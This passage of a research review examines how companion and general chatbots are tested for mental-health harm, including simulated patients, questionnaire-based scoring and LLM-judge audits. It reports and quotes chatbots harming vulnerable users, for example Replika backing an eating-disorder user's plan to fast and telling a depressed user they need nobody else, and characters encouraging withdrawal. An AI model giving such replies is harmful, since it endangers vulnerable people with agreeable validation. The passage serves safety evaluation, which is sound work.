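The larger study, *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026), did compare chatbots with and without an added layer. Its 227 participants talked to a plain language model, the same model with a clinical reasoning layer, or a human therapist. Clinicians who didn't know which was which scored the layered version 43% higher than the plain one for skill in CBT. They also usually preferred it on criteria that included avoiding harm to patients.

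This is good evidence that an added layer can improve what a chatbot says to real people, although it comes from Limbic, the company that makes the layer. The evidence that the layer reduces symptoms is weaker. Among users of Limbic's app, 52% of those with the most exposure to the layer recovered, compared with 33% of those with less exposure. But the layer is most active during structured therapy sessions, and people who complete more of these sessions may differ in other ways, such as motivation.

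In both studies, the chatbot played a therapist, so the second system helped it do what it was already instructed to do. EmoGuard, by contrast, has to advise characters such as Sukuna, who is instructed to be cruel.

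## Whether simulated patients can stand in for real users

Simulation spares vulnerable people and, as Qiu and colleagues point out, is cheap. At the speed of Character.AI's characters, all the replies in 576 ten-round conversations would take about five to eight hours. Simulation is also repeatable. Unlike a real person, a simulated patient starts every conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so researchers can change the character and keep the patient the same.

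These advantages matter little unless simulated patients react roughly as real people would, and the researchers make conflicting statements about whether they do. In the preprint's abstract, Qiu and colleagues write that emotionally engaging dialogues "can lead to psychological deterioration in vulnerable users", and they support this with the 34.4% figure. In an appendix to the EMNLP version, they write that the simulated users' states don't reflect actual patient risks and that "no risk inference or real-world generalization is possible or intended". In the limitations section of the same version, they concede only that simulated users may not fully reflect how real patients behave.

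No vulnerable user took part in the experiments, so the claim in the abstract is too strong. The concession in the appendix goes too far the other way, because if the experiments supported no inference about risk, there would be little point in running them or in building EmoGuard on the results. It is more defensible to treat a bad score as a reason to examine a character more closely. How strong a reason it is depends on how closely simulated patients resemble people, which several research groups measured in 2026.

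### How simulated patients talk

In *PSI-Bench*, Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026) compared simulated patients with real people in conversations about depression. They tested PATIENT-Ψ, the method behind EmoEval's patients, and another method, Roleplay-doh, each with seven language models. They built each simulated patient from the profile of a person in a real transcript, then had it talk for up to 16 turns with a language model playing a counsellor.

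People averaged 18 words per message, while simulated patients averaged between 64 and 319, depending on the method and model. At any given turn, roughly 30–50% of people wrote something emotionally neutral, which simulated patients almost never did after the opening. Simulated patients also differed less from one another than people did in how varied their vocabulary was.

At every turn of the conversation, more than 40% of the real people were still going over their problem without much reflection. Simulated patients began to move past that stage around the third turn, and by the fourth their messages were rapidly becoming more positive. Mental-health professionals who read excerpts described the less realistic patients as too polished and self-aware.

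PATIENT-Ψ outperformed Roleplay-doh with almost every model, so Qiu and colleagues chose the better of the two methods. GPT-4o wasn't among the seven models tested, but PATIENT-Ψ with the related GPT-4.1 mini ranked only eighth of the 14 combinations. The human data used for comparison is also imperfect, since some of the people were acting and others were crowd workers, because privacy rules make most real therapy transcripts unavailable.

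EmoEval could miss harm because the simulated patients turn optimistic early. A character's remarks might leave a real person feeling worthless for the rest of the evening, while a simulated patient that tends to recover by the fourth message may say it feels more hopeful. GPT-4o reads that message in the transcript when it fills in the second questionnaire. If the score stays level or falls as a result, EmoEval counts the conversation as harmless.

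However, Hoang and colleagues were evaluating simulators meant for training counsellors, so they measured this drift in conversations with a supportive counsellor, where some improvement is expected. Simulated patients may improve because language models tend to go along with whoever they are talking to. If so, a patient that readily accepts a counsellor's reassurance might accept Sukuna's contempt just as readily, and EmoEval would exaggerate the harm. Nobody has measured which effect is larger with a hostile character. Actors could provide a human comparison by playing depressed users in conversations with such a character, without involving anyone who is ill.

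### How they fill in questionnaires

*The Average Patient* (2026) compares the questionnaire answers of 17 models, including GPT-4o, with those of real people. In the main experiments, the researchers gave each model a one-line description naming a severity, such as moderate depression. For the PHQ-9, the real answers came from 41,714 adults in a US health survey. The researchers compared forms with the same total score because people can reach the same total in very different ways.

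Take two people who both score 9. One has trouble with sleep, energy and appetite nearly every day (3 points each) and no other symptoms. The other has the same level of trouble with mood, self-worth and concentration. Adding up the differences on every item gives 18 points. The researchers' measure of variety is the average of this sum over pairs of forms:

$$D(t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k} |X_k - X'_k|\right]$$

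Here X and X′ are two randomly chosen forms with the same total t, and k runs over the items. If everyone in a group answered "several days" to all nine items, each person would also score 9, but D would be zero.

The simulated patients were much closer to that uniform group. Across the questionnaires, their answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less than those of real respondents with the same total score. On PHQ-9 forms with totals from 15 to 24, every model reported all of the first eight symptoms at least 99% of the time. The researchers attribute this to models picking the level typical of the stated severity and applying it to nearly every symptom.

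Playing a part doesn't by itself make people answer "not at all" less often. In a separate study that the researchers reanalysed, healthy students told to fake the after-effects of an injury gave that answer about as often as injured students with the same total scores. The models gave it at most 0.37 times as often.

EmoEval's patients have much fuller profiles than a single line, which should help somewhat. Even with detailed personas from two published simulators, though, the models' answers varied 1.6 to 4.8 times less than real ones. The sample patient in the EmoAgent paper is an exception, with no trouble on two of the nine items. But the 50 profiles that Qiu and colleagues used to compare GPT-4o with Claude 3 Haiku look more uniform. On the item about feeling bad about oneself, GPT-4o's patients averaged 2.96 out of 3, so at least 48 of the 50 gave the highest answer.

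That is a problem for a before-and-after test, because a patient already at the maximum can't score higher on that item, however viciously a character attacks their self-worth. If the three depressed patients in the main experiment were like most of the 50, the PHQ-9 could not have detected further damage to their self-worth, one of the most obvious effects of talking to Sukuna.

*The Average Patient* also offers a partial remedy, which is to give the model a real respondent's symptom profile to express in an interview. This recovered half to two thirds of the variety in those profiles. EmoEval could build its patients this way, though three patients per disorder would still cover only a narrow range of people.

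### Where the scores agree with people's

Other results are more favourable to simulation. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (Keough, 2026) cites a study by Villarreal-Zegarra and Bellido-Boza in which synthetic PHQ-9 answers fitted the questionnaire's expected structure well and were internally consistent. In Keough's own experiment, models rarely produced implausible cases. Only 2.7% of cases with elevated scores broke the diagnostic rule that depression requires low mood or loss of interest, compared with 10.4% expected by chance.

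As groups, though, Keough's simulated people were too depressed, scoring 2.8 to 5.5 points above comparable US adults on the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its self-harm item. This matters less for EmoEval than for a survey, because EmoEval's patients are supposed to be ill, while Keough asked for typical members of demographic groups.

In a closer parallel, *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) had six models play five patients from published case reports with known questionnaire scores. On a scale from 0 to 6, every model came within half a point of the most severe patient's score of 5.25, but the models scored 1.4 to 2.7 points above the mildest patient's 2.64. Models can apparently play someone who is very ill but struggle to play someone moderately ill, who has more room to get worse.

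### Whether the scores change as a person's would

Some of these errors might not affect EmoEval's results, which depend on how a simulated patient's score changes over a chat. If the score were five points too high both before and after, the change would still be correct. But the score has to change as a real person's would, and none of these studies tested whether it does.

Haase and colleagues had five models play patients in a conversation with a neutral listener, who asked simple questions and offered no opinions. The simulated patients filled in a questionnaire after the third, sixth and ninth exchanges. For four of the five models, the average score rose by 0.08 to 0.22 points on a six-point scale between the third and ninth exchanges.

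The rise is clinically small, as the researchers say. It still raises doubt about EmoEval, because scores rose in a setup similar to the harmless-chatbot comparison that Qiu and colleagues didn't run. The rise was concentrated in the five items about restricting food, which increased by an average of 0.21 to 0.74 points each. Together that is about one to four points, and a one-point rise is enough to count as deterioration in EmoEval. The result may not carry over to depression or to GPT-4o. Talking about food might also raise a real patient's score, but Haase and colleagues had no human conversations for comparison.

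A simulated patient's answers can also vary between runs. Keough found that, at default settings, a third of simulated patients moved to a different severity category when the same prompt was run twice. EmoEval avoids most of this by setting the temperature to 0, which made GPT-4o-mini much steadier in Keough's tests but barely helped GLM-4.7. But Keough argues that a low temperature only hides the variation and doesn't make the model's underlying judgement more certain. A one-point rise in EmoEval might therefore mean that the chat moved GPT-4o from one answer to another that was almost as likely beforehand.

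The method could be tested directly without harming anyone. Healthy volunteers could report their mood before and after talking to an ordinary chatbot, using a questionnaire about the present moment rather than the PHQ-9, which covers the past two weeks. A model would then receive each volunteer's first answers and transcript and estimate the second set of answers. Accurate estimates wouldn't prove that the method works for ill people talking to cruel characters, but inaccurate ones would be a good reason to distrust it in those cases.

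### Scoring the chatbot instead of the user

Other researchers also simulate users, but they have an LLM judge, a language model working from written criteria, score what the chatbot says rather than trying to measure how the simulated user feels. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses this design in SIM-VAIL, a test of general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) applies it to Replika, a popular companion app. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compares companion apps with general chatbots using MIRROR-Eval, which simulates people who are thinking about or planning suicide.

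| Test | Model playing the user | Model giving the scores | Basis of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmoEval | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | The user's questionnaire answers |
| SIM-VAIL | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 mental-health ratings of the chatbot's behaviour |
| Replika study | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | Whether each reply is harmful |
| MIRROR-Eval | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5.4 | Nine types of harmful behaviour in the replies |

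SIM-VAIL covers 810 conversations with nine chatbots. Its simulated users combine five vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, with six aims, such as seeking approval for a risky plan. The chatbots behaved worst when the simulated user had psychosis or mania. Weilnhammer and colleagues also simulated healthy users with the same six kinds of aim, a comparison EmoEval lacks, and found the chatbots' replies to them significantly less concerning.

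Scoring replies also lets researchers find where a conversation goes wrong. Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning than in the unaltered version, and the difference was still detectable five turns later. EmoGuard relies on a similar idea, that a better reply improves the conversation that follows.

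This design may be most useful for catching harm that feels pleasant. Juneja and Lomidze collected 1,674 exchanges between Replika and nine simulated users, and the judge labelled 15.2% of Replika's replies harmful. Most of the harmful replies sounded supportive. When a user with an eating disorder planned to go a day without food, Replika promised its support "in sticking to your plan tomorrow, no matter what". It told a depressed user, "You don't need anyone else."

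The cruel characters in the EmoAgent tests also encouraged users to withdraw from others, but Replika does so in affectionate language. A lonely person who is told they need nobody else may well feel better that evening. A questionnaire completed right after the chat would then show an improvement, but a judge reading the reply can still flag it.

Results from Character.AI also suggest that the friendlier characters Qiu and colleagues left out are worth testing. When Juneja and Lomidze repeated their study there, the judge labelled 35.7% of replies harmful. Liao and colleagues counted "red flags", or instances of harmful behaviour, in conversations with three of the platform's characters. They found at least five in 87% of conversations with Bully Cheerleader, 85% with Best Friend and 93% with Therapist.

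Over MIRROR-Eval's 960 conversations, each 20 turns long, companion apps averaged 15.1 red flags per conversation and general chatbots averaged 5.0. But the general chatbots varied widely. Grok 4.3 had 12.0, the same as the companion app Replika, while GPT-5.5 had 2.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 had 1.4. Whether a product is sold as a companion therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will respond to someone in a crisis.

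### How far to trust the judge

Anyone can check a chatbot's score by reading its reply, but a simulated patient's estimated mood is harder to check. Weilnhammer and colleagues had 27 doctors rate individual exchanges from SIM-VAIL. The doctors' ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.49 and with each other's at 0.41. The judge therefore agreed with a typical doctor at least as well as another doctor did, although neither correlation is high. When GPT-5.2 rescored the same conversations, its overall risk scores correlated with the original judge's at 0.91.

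The other two judges have weaker support. Juneja and Lomidze report that GPT-5 matched human labels of harm in 86.8% of 250 exchanges. But if about 15% of the sample was harmful, as in the full set, a judge that called every reply harmless would have matched the human labels about 85% of the time. Liao and colleagues asked six experts whether MIRROR-Eval's definitions made sense. The experts mostly agreed that they did, but their answers don't show whether GPT-5.4 applied the definitions correctly.

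The simulated user still affects the results, because the chatbot replies to its messages. Weilnhammer and colleagues instructed their simulated users to draw out failures, and Juneja and Lomidze steered theirs into high-risk scenarios. So the 15.2% does not estimate how often Replika gives harmful replies in everyday use, and EmoEval's rates for Character.AI have the same limitation.

Even a perfect judge could only establish that a reply was bad, not that it harmed anyone. One person might read it and close the app, while another might act on it. A user could also be harmed without receiving any bad replies, by talking to a pleasant character every night instead of sleeping or seeing friends. Weilnhammer and colleagues therefore warn against using SIM-VAIL to predict risk for individuals. To find out whether flagged replies lead to harm, researchers would have to follow real users over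 time and see whether those who receive more of them get worse than others who were equally ill at the start.
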